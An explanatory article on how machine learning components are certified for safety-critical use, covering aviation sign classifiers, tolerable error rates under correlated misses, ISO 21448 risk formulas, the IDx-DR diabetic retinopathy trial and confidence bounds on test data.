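# Certifying machine learning models that make errors, and finding their remaining failure modes

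## What does safety certification ask for, and why do learned models still make errors?

Safety certification is a procedure in which a third party gives "written assurance" that a product meets stated requirements, according to the standard definition used in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021). In aviation, the third party that examines the product is a government authority, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the authority consults the manufacturer and sets the certification basis, meaning the regulations that apply and any special conditions. The manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance, which is its plan for satisfying them. For example, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable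 way to comply with a general rule on installed equipment, and manufacturers may propose another.

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. In the most common kind, engineers collect many inputs, such as photographs, and label each with the right answer. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers well. This works for tasks such as recognising pedestrians, for which nobody has managed to write adequate rules. But a model that does well on its examples will still get some new inputs wrong, so a certificate for a system that contains one has to rest on an argument that the system stays acceptably safe despite these errors.

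### A camera that reads airport signs

One example is a system that reads the signs beside runways and taxiways, designed by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) in *Runway Sign Classifier*. A neural network (a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic units) takes images from a forward-facing camera, marks where a sign is and names its type. The paper considers three uses. The system could point out signs on a display to pilots who are looking out of the window anyway. It could act as a safety monitor that warns the crew, or brakes, when the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without the controller's approval. It could also help to steer an aircraft that taxis by itself.

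A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. The obvious hazard here is an aircraft rolling towards a runway when nobody on board has noticed the sign. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, found that the functional safety standard for road vehicles counted only harm from malfunctioning behaviour. They wanted a wider definition, because a driver who trusts the automation enough to stop watching the road is in danger even when nothing malfunctions. The same is true of a pilot who has come to rely on the sign display.

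Developers have to meet stricter standards when the possible consequences of a failure are more severe. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that engineers rate the effect of losing each function on a scale from no safety effect to catastrophic. That rating, along with any protection in the system's architecture, determines a development assurance level from E to A, with A the strictest. Dmitriev and colleagues put the pilot display at level D, since the pilots still keep watch, and the safety monitor at C. Autonomous taxiing would need B or A, depending on the category of aircraft. The same network could in principle be used in all three, which differ in how much depends on it.

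The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system has to work. For the sign classifier, Dmitriev and colleagues turned these conditions into requirements on the image data:

- three airports (San Francisco, Boston Logan and San Diego)
- fair weather, rain, snow and fog
- dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk
- distances from 10 to 16 metres, in three bands
- three bands each for the camera's height and its sideways offset from the sign

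The listed conditions can be combined in 1,296 ways, but the requirements specify images from each condition, not every combination. The list doesn't include night, so good results on these images provide no evidence about how a model performs on a taxiway at night.

Finally, someone has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. For the sign monitor, the top claim might be that the crew gets a warning before the aircraft passes a holding-position sign. Claims about the camera, the network and the cockpit display would support it. Engineers know how to justify the claims about the camera and the display,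 but the claims about the network are harder to justify.

### Hardware gets a number, software gets a process

The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* points out that steel axles corrode and crack, and that whether one axle breaks is largely independent of whether another does. Engineers can therefore estimate how often a given kind of axle breaks and calculate how much safety a spare part adds. In civil aviation, safety assessors start from a quantitative safety objective, the highest acceptable probability of a harmful event, and divide it among the components. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) notes that in conventional systems they have divided it only among hardware components.

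Software fails because of mistakes in the program rather than wear. A mistake causes a failure whenever circumstances trigger it, and a second copy of the program fails in the same circumstances. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, therefore requires a rigorous development process in which developers write requirements, trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code, and test the result. Stricter assurance levels require more of this work. The aim is to find and remove mistakes, and nobody assigns a failure probability to the finished program. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote the standard's warning that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

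Daniels and Tudor think the standard is right about this, and they give two good examples. In the first, a program that mishandles 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and it fails the next day. In the second, a program has a counter that overflows after 65,535 runs. A tester who stops at 65,535 runs will have seen no failures, but the next run will fail.

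Ladkin and Littlewood, whose argument Daniels and Tudor set out to rebut, hold that software failures form a random process when seen from outside, because nobody knows when an input that causes a failure will arrive. They accept that a program which fails in certain circumstances will always fail when those exact circumstances recur. Standards are also divided on this question. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, accepts statistical evidence about software, but DO-178C does not.

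### A model that never changes and is still wrong somewhere

The process used for ordinary software is hard to apply to a trained model. A developer can trace a line of code to a requirement, but can't do the same for one of a model's several million numbers. There is also no complete requirement to trace them to. Salay and colleagues asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and suspected that such categories need examples as well as rules. The training examples serve as the specification, and they are necessarily incomplete. If the model doesn't keep learning in use, its numbers stay fixed and the same image always produces the same output, but the model is still wrong on some possible inputs, and nobody can list those inputs in advance.

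Pai gives such a model a failure probability anyway, by placing the chance in the inputs. Write *f* for the model, *X* for the set of all possible inputs, and *y* for the correct output for an input *x*. Then

$$\Pr(f(x) \neq y) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

where Pr<sub>X</sub>(*x*) is how often the input *x* occurs in use, and **1**<sub>f</sub>(*x*) equals 1 if the model gets *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. In words: take every input on which the model is wrong, and add up how often each of them occurs. Nothing here requires the model itself to behave randomly. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers, Pai also proves in a few lines that this sum equals the generalisation error, the expected error rate on new inputs drawn as they occur in use, if every wrong answer counts as 1 and every right answer as 0. That is useful, because machine learning researchers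 already estimate generalisation error from test data.

A hypothetical sign detector misses every sign in snow and reads all others correctly. Its failure probability is 0.001 at an airport where one image in a thousand shows snow, but 0.05 at an airport where one in twenty does, even though the network is the same. A failure probability therefore describes a model together with its operational design domain, and means little without a careful account of how often each kind of input occurs.

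*Planning for Mistakes* calls it "a dangerous path" to treat a model's mistakes as random. Its hypothetical example is an obstacle detector for driverless trains that is right 99.99 percent of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. Pai's definition can accommodate this detector, since the sum includes wheelchair users as often as they appear. But the sum is the same whether a given error rate is spread over all passengers or concentrated on one group, so the errors also need to be categorized.

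The overflowing counter, one of Daniels and Tudor's two programs, isn't a problem for Pai's approach, because it depends on memory and the network in Pai's example keeps none from one image to the next. The leap-year program does show a problem, because testing can miss failures that occur only at certain times. If a team collects all its test images between May and September, the detector that is blind in snow will pass.

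### Where the errors come from

Some errors have their origin in the input. A distant sign in fog may leave too little trace in the image for anyone to read it, and no amount of training will put the information back. The National Academies list several further causes that lie in the learning:

- The training data may have gaps, such as no images of one airport in the rain.
- Training tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones.
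- A model may latch on to a coincidence. One system that told bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.
- People make the labels by drawing a box around each object and naming it, and they sometimes misplace the box, choose the wrong name or overlook the object.
- The world produces things that nobody foresaw, even inside the operational design domain.

Perception systems built this way, the report concludes, "will never be perfect", and designers have to plan for that.

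Delseny and colleagues divide a model's error mathematically into three parts. Approximation error arises because the family of functions that a network can represent may not contain the right one. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample, so the function that fits them best may not be the best in the family. Optimisation error arises because the training algorithm may stop before it reaches the best-fitting function. More data helps reduce estimation error but not approximation error.

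Learned models do fall short of what safety engineers are used to, but the gap is easy to overstate because the two fields' usual figures measure different things. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports a remark by George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent, whereas in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹". Targets near 10⁻⁹ usually concern dangerous failures of a whole system per hour of operation, while 95 percent is typically the share of inputs a model gets right. Converting one to the other requires a calculation that depends on what the rest of the system does with a wrong output.

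### Errors, system failures and failure modes

An error is a single model output that differs from the correct one. A system failure occurs when the whole system doesn't do what it must, and one error doesn't necessarily cause it. Pai works with a system similar to the sign classifier, an emergency braking system whose network looks for no-entry signs. The system examines twelve images in a row and confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least six. The network can therefore miss the sign several times on the approach, and the crew still gets its alert. Pai acknowledges that successive images resemble one another, which weakens this protection. If snow makes the network miss the sign in one image, it will probably do so in the next eleven.

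A system can also fail while the network is right, for example if the cockpit display breaks. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* counts malfunction and unintended function as failures, as well as loss of function, so braking hard for a sign that does not exist would be a failure. Terminology varies across the literature. Delseny and colleagues mostly use "fault" for the presumed cause of a failure, and warn that "error" has a separate meaning in learning theory.

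A failure mode is a recurring way of going wrong, described by the kind of error and the conditions in which it occurs. For example, a model might repeatedly miss holding-position signs in fog from beyond 14 metres, whereas one missed sign in one image is just an error. A failure mode that remains when the developers submit the model for approval is called a residual failure mode. Salay and colleagues argued in 2017 that faults in a learned component can only raise its error rate, so it has just one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. That is true, but too coarse to help an authority decide whether aircraft may use the system in fog.

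### Data kept from the developers

To find a model's errors or failure modes, an assessor needs data that played no part in its development. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), from the aviation company Xwing, is built around this need. Under its proposal, developers have a training set, from which the model learns, and a validation set, which they would ordinarily use to compare versions of the model and choose settings. A third set of labelled data, the certification set, is kept out of development entirely and used to judge the finished model. Ideally, an independent party collects it. At a minimum, its images must come from separate flights, presumably because images taken seconds apart on one flight are nearly identical.

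Acceptable performance on the certification set should imply acceptable performance in the operational domain. The set therefore has to cover the domain, ideally with conditions in about the proportions in which they occur in use, which are also the weights in the sum in Pai's definition. Gariel and colleagues suggest separate limits on missed and false detections for particular situations, rather than a single deciding score. They would tolerate weaker performance in rare and less dangerous situations, provided that the model does well in more dangerous ones, such as when another aircraft is very close.

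They also call perfect performance on the certification set "unlikely" and suggest that explaining the model's failures there may help in understanding its failure modes. They mention this in one sentence, among possible extensions to the framework, and give no procedure. Dmitriev and colleagues do report an average precision of 100 percent for one network in their sign classifier, but the test images came from a flight simulator, and the team did not rely on that score alone. They ran a second network of a different design alongside the first and blocked the output whenever the two disagreed by more than a set amount.

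Gariel and colleagues tried parts of their framework on a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. They trained it on 724 labelled images from flight tests and tested it on another 379, on which it reached an average precision of 79 percent. Average precision combines the share of aircraft a detector finds with the share of its detections that are real. The researchers then sorted the test images into four bins by distance to the other aircraft, with limits at 375, 750, 1,115 and 1,500 metres, and scored each bin separately. As they had expected, the detector did better at closer range.

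Gariel and colleagues were demonstrating the method and state that they did not intend the model for certification. The 379 images were split into four bins averaging about 95 each, which is enough to show a trend but little more. Still, a score that falls with distance points to a possible failure mode. Whether it would matter depends on how early a pilot or an autopilot must know about another aircraft to turn away from it, which can't be determined from a test set score.

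## How large an error rate can a certified system tolerate?

The tolerable error rate depends on what an error can lead to, so safety engineers derive it from the quantitative safety objective for the whole system. They use the model's share of that objective to calculate how often it may be wrong on a single input. The calculation is short, and most of the difficulty is in the assumption about whether errors occur one at a time or in runs.

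### From a hazard to a miss rate

Pai works through the full calculation for the aircraft emergency braking system, whose network detects no-entry signs. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) assessed an earlier version of the system, and Pai keeps most of that paper's figures. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai considers only the alert that warns the crew when the aircraft nears a restricted area.

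Pilots have to watch for the signs anyway, so when an alert is missing, they lose a backup. The assessment therefore rates the failure as minor, which in aviation guidance means "a slight reduction of functional capabilities or safety margins" or a comparably mild effect. A minor failure may occur with a probability of at most 10⁻³ per flight hour, or once in a thousand hours on average.

At that rate, a four-hour flight has an allowance of 4×10⁻³. Hardware faults and a broken warning display can also stop the alert, so the learned component gets a tenth of that, 4×10⁻⁴ per flight, for failing to confirm a sign that is there. An average flight involves two no-entry signs, and halving the figure gives 2×10⁻⁴. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, but given the halving, it reads more naturally as a limit per sign.

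The aircraft's speed and brakes limit the component to twelve images in which to find a sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes can slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second. Reacting and stopping take about 66 metres. Detection starts at 85 metres, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the twelve images. The component needs at least six detections, in any order, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images.

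Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next no more likely, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(\text{sign not confirmed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{12-i}$$

The first factor counts the ways to choose which *i* of the twelve images are misses, and the other two give the probability of each pattern. With a miss rate of 10 percent, the probability of exactly seven misses is 4.7×10⁻⁵, and eight or more add very little. The total is 5.0×10⁻⁵ per sign, a quarter of the budget. If the budget covers a whole taxi operation with two signs, the component uses half of it. The total for one sign reaches the full budget of 2×10⁻⁴ at a miss rate of about 12.4 percent, which Pai makes the limit for the network's generalisation error. Pai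 asks for 10 percent or less in testing to leave a margin.

So a network that overlooks one sign image in ten can be good enough for this use, but the result depends on the miss rate and the voting rule. At a miss rate of 5 percent, the component fails a hundred times less often than at 10 percent, and at 20 percent it fails about twenty times as often as the budget allows. The formula would allow a miss rate of about 17 percent if five hits were enough, but only about 8 percent if the component needed seven. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues required five hits and used a rougher formula, which gave them a limit of 19 percent.

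The same formula permits surprisingly high error rates even for dangerous functions. In civil aviation, catastrophic failures must stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour, as Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) note in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. That is a million times stricter than the limit for minor failures. If the component's limit is tightened by the same factor, to 2×10⁻¹⁰, the formula still permits a miss rate of 1.6 percent per image. A network that is right 98.4 percent of the time would then be fit for a function whose failure is catastrophic, and 95 percent accuracy would be nearly enough. This result is implausible, and it arises because the formula assumes that errors are independent.

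### Twelve images of one sign

Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show almost the same scene, so the misses are not independent, as Pai acknowledges.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give an example from a public driving dataset. A laser-based detector followed a car for some time, lost it for three time steps and then found it again. The car was far away, and black surfaces absorb laser light. A tracking program that treats misses as independent events, each with a probability of 5 percent, calculates a probability of 0.11 that the car still exists after three misses in a row. Motro and Ghosh added a variable for whether an object is currently detectable, and let that state persist for a while. With this change, the probability after the same three misses is 0.875. The modified program also tracked vehicles better with all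 three detectors they tried.

The same idea applies to the signs. Suppose that one sign in 1,000 is undetectable, perhaps because of dirt or a low sun behind it, and that the network misses each of the others in 10 percent of images, independently. The average miss rate rises only from 10 to 10.1 percent, but the component now fails on at least one sign in 1,000, five times the budget. If every miss is persistent, so that the network detects 90 percent of signs in all twelve images and the other 10 percent in none, the vote among the images doesn't help and the component fails on one sign in ten.

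Real errors probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe a model for such cases, the beta-binomial, which other researchers have used for sensors that tend to fail together. Applied to the signs, it lets the miss rate vary from one sign to the next. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the misses in any two images puts the component far over budget:

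| Pattern of misses | Average miss rate per image | Probability of not confirming a sign | Compared with the budget of 2×10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 5.0×10⁻⁵ | a quarter |
| Independent | 12.4% | 2.0×10⁻⁴ | equal |
| One sign in 1,000 never detected, the rest independent | 10.1% | 1.05×10⁻³ | 5 times |
| Correlation of 0.1 between images | 10% | 8.1×10⁻³ | 40 times |
| Every miss persistent | 10% | 0.1 | 500 times |

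Pai still defends the independence assumption, arguing that the binomial model is used only to write the requirements, which meet the safety objective by construction. In Pai's view, independence would matter when a team verifies that the finished component meets those requirements, so that step must use correlated data, such as the image sequences a real camera produces, and not the binomial model. Pai also reasons that random behaviour lies between perfect detection and consistent failure, and concludes that any component shown to meet the requirements will also meet the objective.

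That conclusion holds for Pai's requirement that applies the limit of 2×10⁻⁴ directly to the confirmation of signs, but not for the requirement on single images. If a network misses one sign in 1,000 in every image and misses the others in 9.9 percent of images, its average miss rate is just under 10 percent. It passes the per-image test, but the component fails five times as often as the limit allows. The 10 percent figure is a sensible target for training the network, but an authority needs evidence about whole encounters with signs, and establishing a rate as low as 2×10⁻⁴ takes far more data than establishing one of 10 percent.

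The budget also leaves little room for persistent misses. The component can tolerate only about three undetectable signs in 20,000 if its miss rate on the other signs is 10 percent. Identifying the undetectable signs and what they have in common is therefore more useful than lowering the average miss rate by another percentage point.

Road vehicles have the same problem with higher stakes. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped car. The tracking program drops the stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred 10 percent of the time, the probability of fourteen in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴, which is negligible. But misses are not independent when the detector cannot recognise a particular car in a particular light, and it will then miss the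 car all fourteen times.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) aims for at most 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour caused by sensing mistakes. It proposes building several sensing subsystems and going by the majority, so that each subsystem can have a much higher error rate than the whole. This still relies on the subsystems' errors being approximately independent, and the paper argues that some pairs of sensors have unrelated errors. Independence is more plausible for a camera and a radar than for two consecutive images from one camera, but someone has to check it for the conditions in which the car will drive.

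A partial remedy is to do the calculation separately for each condition. *The missing link* (2021) sets out a safety case that connects errors in single frames to dangerous sequences of errors, such as repeated wrong positions that make a car misjudge an oncoming vehicle's speed and turn left in front of it. The connecting formula can differ between conditions, since rain or snow may cause a whole run of errors. Once a team has separated out the rainy sequences, the errors within each group should be closer to independent, though not fully, because no list of conditions includes every reason a network might miss a particular object.

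### Adding up the risk over conditions

Conditions differ in how often they occur, in how often the model errs in them and in how much harm an error does. A general formula for the risk combines all three:

$$R = \sum_{c} P(c)\; e(c)\; s(c)$$

Here *P*(*c*) is the exposure, or how often condition *c* occurs; *e*(*c*) is the error rate in that condition; and *s*(*c*) is the severity, or the average harm from an error there. The severity has to account for the chance that a pilot, driver or other part of the system catches the error in time.

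Suppose that 5 percent of sign encounters happen in fog, and that the braking system's learned component fails to confirm one sign in 500 in fog and one in 100,000 otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 1.1×10⁻⁴, which is within the budget. In fog, however, the rate is ten times the budget, and about 91 percent of all failures happen there. Failures in fog are also more dangerous. In clear weather the pilot will usually notice the sign without an alert, but fog hides it from the pilot as well as the camera. If a failure in fog is ten times as likely to end with the aircraft past the sign, fog accounts for 99 percent of the risk.

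An authority can set a limit for each important condition as well as one overall. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing automated driving, suggests a maximum crash rate for each class of severity, expressed for example as an average distance between crashes. It also caps the probability that the vehicle behaves dangerously in a given set of driving conditions, based on how often it encounters them.

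A per-condition limit also protects people whom a limit on the average error rate would miss. A crew based somewhere foggy, for example, faces much more risk than the average across all airports and weather. The limits cover only the conditions a team has listed, and the team may discover an important condition only after sorting the model's errors.

The formula needs a clear definition of an error, which is harder to give when the model outputs a number instead of a yes or no. In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with the helicopter manufacturer Leonardo, Dalla Corte (2026) works on a model that predicts trajectory changes for a runway alignment system. Because such a prediction is almost never exactly right, Dalla Corte counts how often the deviation exceeds a threshold, and proposes three requirements, on the model's global performance, its local performance and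 the deviation that operations can tolerate.

Accurate outputs can also be dangerous. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) gives the example of a lane-keeping system at a roadworks site. The network correctly locates the old lane markings and measures the distance to them, but the car steers into the neighbouring lane. An error rate doesn't include this case because the network's outputs were correct, so the sum over errors gives only part of the risk. A team has to find such cases by analysing the hazard.

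### Misses and false alarms

Pai counts only missed signs in the braking example. The fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, also includes alerts when no sign is present, but Pai leaves these for future work and acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic without them.

The omission matters because requiring fewer hits reduces misses but increases false alerts. Suppose the network reports a sign in 10 percent of images that contain none, and these errors are independent. Ten minutes of taxiing contain 500 groups of twelve images. With six hits required, a false alert occurs in about one group in 1,850, or roughly once every four taxi runs. With five required, it occurs in about one group in 230, or about twice per run. Pilots would soon stop paying attention to that alert. The five-hit rule looked better when only misses counted because it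 allowed the network a higher miss rate.

How the two limits should compare depends on the system's role. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a backup brake for automated cars and reports both errors from simulations. With a braking car ahead, the method missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. With traffic crossing the car's path, it commanded braking in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, missing about 24 percent, and braked needlessly in 1.1 percent of 71,497 harmless crossings. The paper defends this balance because the main driving system should already have handled any crossing vehicle that stays visible for several scans. The backup is meant for sudden intrusions, and a needless emergency stop can also be dangerous. A 24 percent miss rate would be indefensible in a car without that main system.

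### Accepted harm per kilometre

The car industry has a standard for harm that arises when a system works as designed but its design isn't good enough for the situation. ISO 21448 calls this field the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. Under the standard, a manufacturer chooses an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, such as a maximum rate of some harm per kilometre or per hour. An example in the annex then works back to a tolerable rate of dangerous behaviour:

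$$R_{HB} = \frac{A_H}{P(E \mid HB)\; P(C \mid E)\; P(S \mid C)}$$

*A*<sub>H</sub> is the accepted rate of harm, and *R*<sub>HB</sub> is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities in the denominator are that the behaviour happens where it can do harm, that nobody manages to control the situation, and that the outcome is severe enough to count.

Suppose a car sometimes makes an emergency stop for no reason, and society accepts one serious collision from such stops every 5 million kilometres (all numbers here are invented). If another car is following closely in one stop out of five, its driver fails to stop in time in one of ten such cases, and half of the resulting collisions are serious, then one needless stop in 100 causes a serious collision. The tolerable rate is therefore one needless stop every 50,000 kilometres. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year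 would experience one about every three years, which may be safe enough but still make the car a poor product.

Putze and colleagues find faults in the standard's formula. Some of its probabilities lack necessary conditions, because the severity of an outcome may depend on the original behaviour as well as on the loss of control. The formula also treats a harm as if only one behaviour could cause it. In their example, sheets of ice fall from the roof of a truck onto an automated car behind. The car may have been following too closely, or it may have started to swerve and been unable to finish. Both behaviours lead to the same injury, so the accepted rate has to cover them together.

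The third fault is assuming that the probabilities are known from field data. How often an automated car drives behind a truck depends partly on the car. It happens more if the system works only in traffic jams or only when following another vehicle, or if its route planner tends to choose motorways. Figures from human drivers or an older system may therefore be wrong for a new one, so each system needs its own evidence.

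Their replacement adds up all the known routes to a harm *H*:

$$P(H) \le \sum_{T,B,E} P(T)\,P(B \mid T)\,P(E \mid B,T)\,P(H \mid E,B,T)$$

*T* is a triggering condition such as ice on a truck's roof, *B* a hazardous behaviour such as following too closely, and *E* a hazardous event such as the ice coming loose with the car close behind. The formula is the earlier sum over conditions, with the path from error to injury written out. The result is an upper bound because the sum double-counts cases where two routes occur together. The bound holds only if the list of routes is complete, which the calculation cannot establish.

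Putze and colleagues' more basic complaint is that the standard promotes numerical criteria in its examples but doesn't require them, so a manufacturer can evaluate every risk qualitatively. The standard also counts injury to people but not damage to property. Its approach is still the most transparent in use, because anyone who disputes the result can see which number they disagree with.

### Comparison with people

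ISO 21448 offers several principles for setting the accepted rate of harm. A manufacturer may reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, match the safety of comparable existing systems, or show that a system prevents more harm than it causes. In practice, the reference point is often human performance.

Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example for automatic emergency braking. Needless braking by the system must be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. The benchmark is the average distance between rear-end collisions, calculated from traffic statistics by dividing the total distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of such collisions. The manufacturer may add a safety factor to make the criterion stricter, and a correction for collisions that followed justified braking.

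The comparison is strict because most needless braking causes no collision, but it is also lenient because it counts collisions that emergency braking can't prevent. Betschinske and colleagues, who note this limit, take the reasoning to be that the system may not cause more collisions than it could prevent. A system held to the full human rate could therefore cause more than it prevents. The people it harms are also different from those it protects, so a driver hit from behind after braking for a phantom obstacle gains nothing from a collision prevented elsewhere.

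In medicine, the human benchmark can be unreliable. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier studies of how well ophthalmologists detect diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage that can cause blindness) by looking into the eye. Measured against expert grading of detailed photographs, the doctors found 33 percent of cases in one study, 34 percent in another and 73 percent in a third. A program that found half of the cases would be much better or much worse than doctors, depending on the study. Under the first two studies' figures, a rule that a machine must only match doctors would let it miss about two thirds of cases.

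### Goals fixed before a trial

The alternative in medicine is to fix the required performance before a trial starts. Abràmoff and colleagues did this for IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor reading them. Regulators measure performance by sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, so a sensitivity of 85 percent means a miss rate of 15 percent. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, and the false alarm rate is the share of them it wrongly flags.

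The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in the United States in 2017. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more detailed pictures, which an independent reading centre graded as the reference standard. The company that makes IDx-DR paid for the trial, but a contractor locked the software beforehand and barred the company from the system and the results until the data were final. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had advised on the trial's goals.

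| | Level the trial had to rule out | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

Of the 819 patients with both a usable reference grading and a result from IDx-DR, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system flagged 173 of them. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, partly on this evidence, as the first autonomous diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine.

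The table contains two candidates for the tolerable miss rate, 15 percent and 25 percent. The goal was 15 percent, and the estimate was lower, at 12.8 percent. But the confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8 percent, a miss rate of 18.2 percent, so the trial did not establish that the true miss rate is below 15 percent. It was required to rule out a sensitivity of 75 percent or less, and it did, showing that the miss rate is well under 25 percent. For specificity, the whole confidence interval lies above the goal.

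The goals are hard to trace to any harm. Abràmoff and colleagues treat sensitivity as a matter of patient safety, because a missed patient may go untreated, whereas a false alarm leads to an appointment with a specialist who can correct it. Yet the minimum the device had to exceed was lower for sensitivity than for specificity. The paper attributes the goals to regulatory requirements and expected enrolment. AEYE-DS, a later device for the same disease, had different goals. It had to exceed 82 percent sensitivity and 87 percent specificity, and achieved about 93 and 91, according to Innolitics' *K221183 · Aeye Health, Inc* (2022). The disease had not changed, so the goals look more like negotiated standards than the results of a calculation like Pai's.

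A single sensitivity figure also doesn't reflect how serious each miss is. In this trial, weighting by severity would improve the system's result, because it flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form, and 136 of the other 160 patients (85 percent). This is limited reassurance, because 38 patients is a small sample and a second imaging technique raised the number with sight-threatening disease to 51, of whom the system flagged 47.

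A system's measured error rate also depends on the reference standard. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of such systems, describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91 percent under one set of grading criteria and 68 percent under another, with the same images and outputs. If a regulator had required 85 percent, the system would have passed under the first definition of the disease and missed the goal by 17 points under the second.

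Results also depend on what happens to patients without a usable picture. In the pivotal trial, the system rejected the images of 33 patients, 10 of whom had the disease. Counting those 10 as misses lowers the sensitivity to 83 percent, below the goal. A clinic that sends every such patient to a specialist misses none of them, so whether it is fair to count them as misses depends on the clinic's procedure. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* likewise found lower sensitivity and specificity when patients with no picture or an unanalysable one were included. In the pivotal trial, Abràmoff and colleagues did test one pessimistic case, in which they assumed that the system was wrong about 40 patients without a completed reference grading. Sensitivity was then 80.7 percent, below the goal but still high enough to rule out a true sensitivity of 75 percent.

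A test's sensitivity, even when measured well, is weak evidence of whether patients will keep their sight. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most evidence on AI analysis of retinal images concerns diagnostic accuracy, and that few trials have followed patient outcomes. The benefit depends on who would otherwise be examined, and in the United States fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. A test that misses 13 percent of cases may prevent a great deal of blindness if it reaches people who would otherwise go untested, but it may cause some if it replaces a better test.

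The tolerable error rate also depends on how often patients are screened. Ophthalmologists recommend yearly eye exams for people with no or mild disease, so a patient whom the system wrongly clears should be checked again the next year. If misses were independent from one year to the next, two visits would reduce the miss rate from 12.8 to 1.6 percent. But a patient whose retina has a lasting feature that misleads the system would get the same wrong result the second time, at least until the disease progressed.

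## How much test data does it take to show that the error rate is low enough?

The amount of test data depends mostly on how low the error rate must be. A team can show that a network misses fewer than 10 percent of signs with only 29 images, provided the network gets all of them right, but showing that an error rate is below 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion trials without an error. These figures hold only if the test items are independent and resemble what the system will meet in use. Camera images from a few flights are not independent, so they can provide much less evidence than the same number of independent images.

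### From a count of errors to a bound

Suppose a team tests a finished model on *n* independent inputs and counts *k* errors. The true error rate may be higher than *k*/*n*, because the sample may have been a lucky one. An upper confidence bound allows for this. It is a value, computed from the results, that lies above the true error rate with a stated confidence, usually 95 percent. The exact binomial bound *p*<sub>U</sub> is the solution of

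$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

The left-hand side is the probability of *k* or fewer errors when the true rate is *p*<sub>U</sub>. At any higher rate, a result this good would occur in less than 5 percent of tests.

With no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − *p*<sub>U</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>, which gives *p*<sub>U</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. This is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Betschinske and colleagues give a general version for road tests, which requires driving a distance of −ln(α) divided by the accepted rate without an incident, where 1 − α is the confidence. The example in ISO 21448 uses only 67 percent confidence, which replaces the 3 with 1.1. Raising the confidence from 67 to 99 percent makes the required distance 4.2 times as long.

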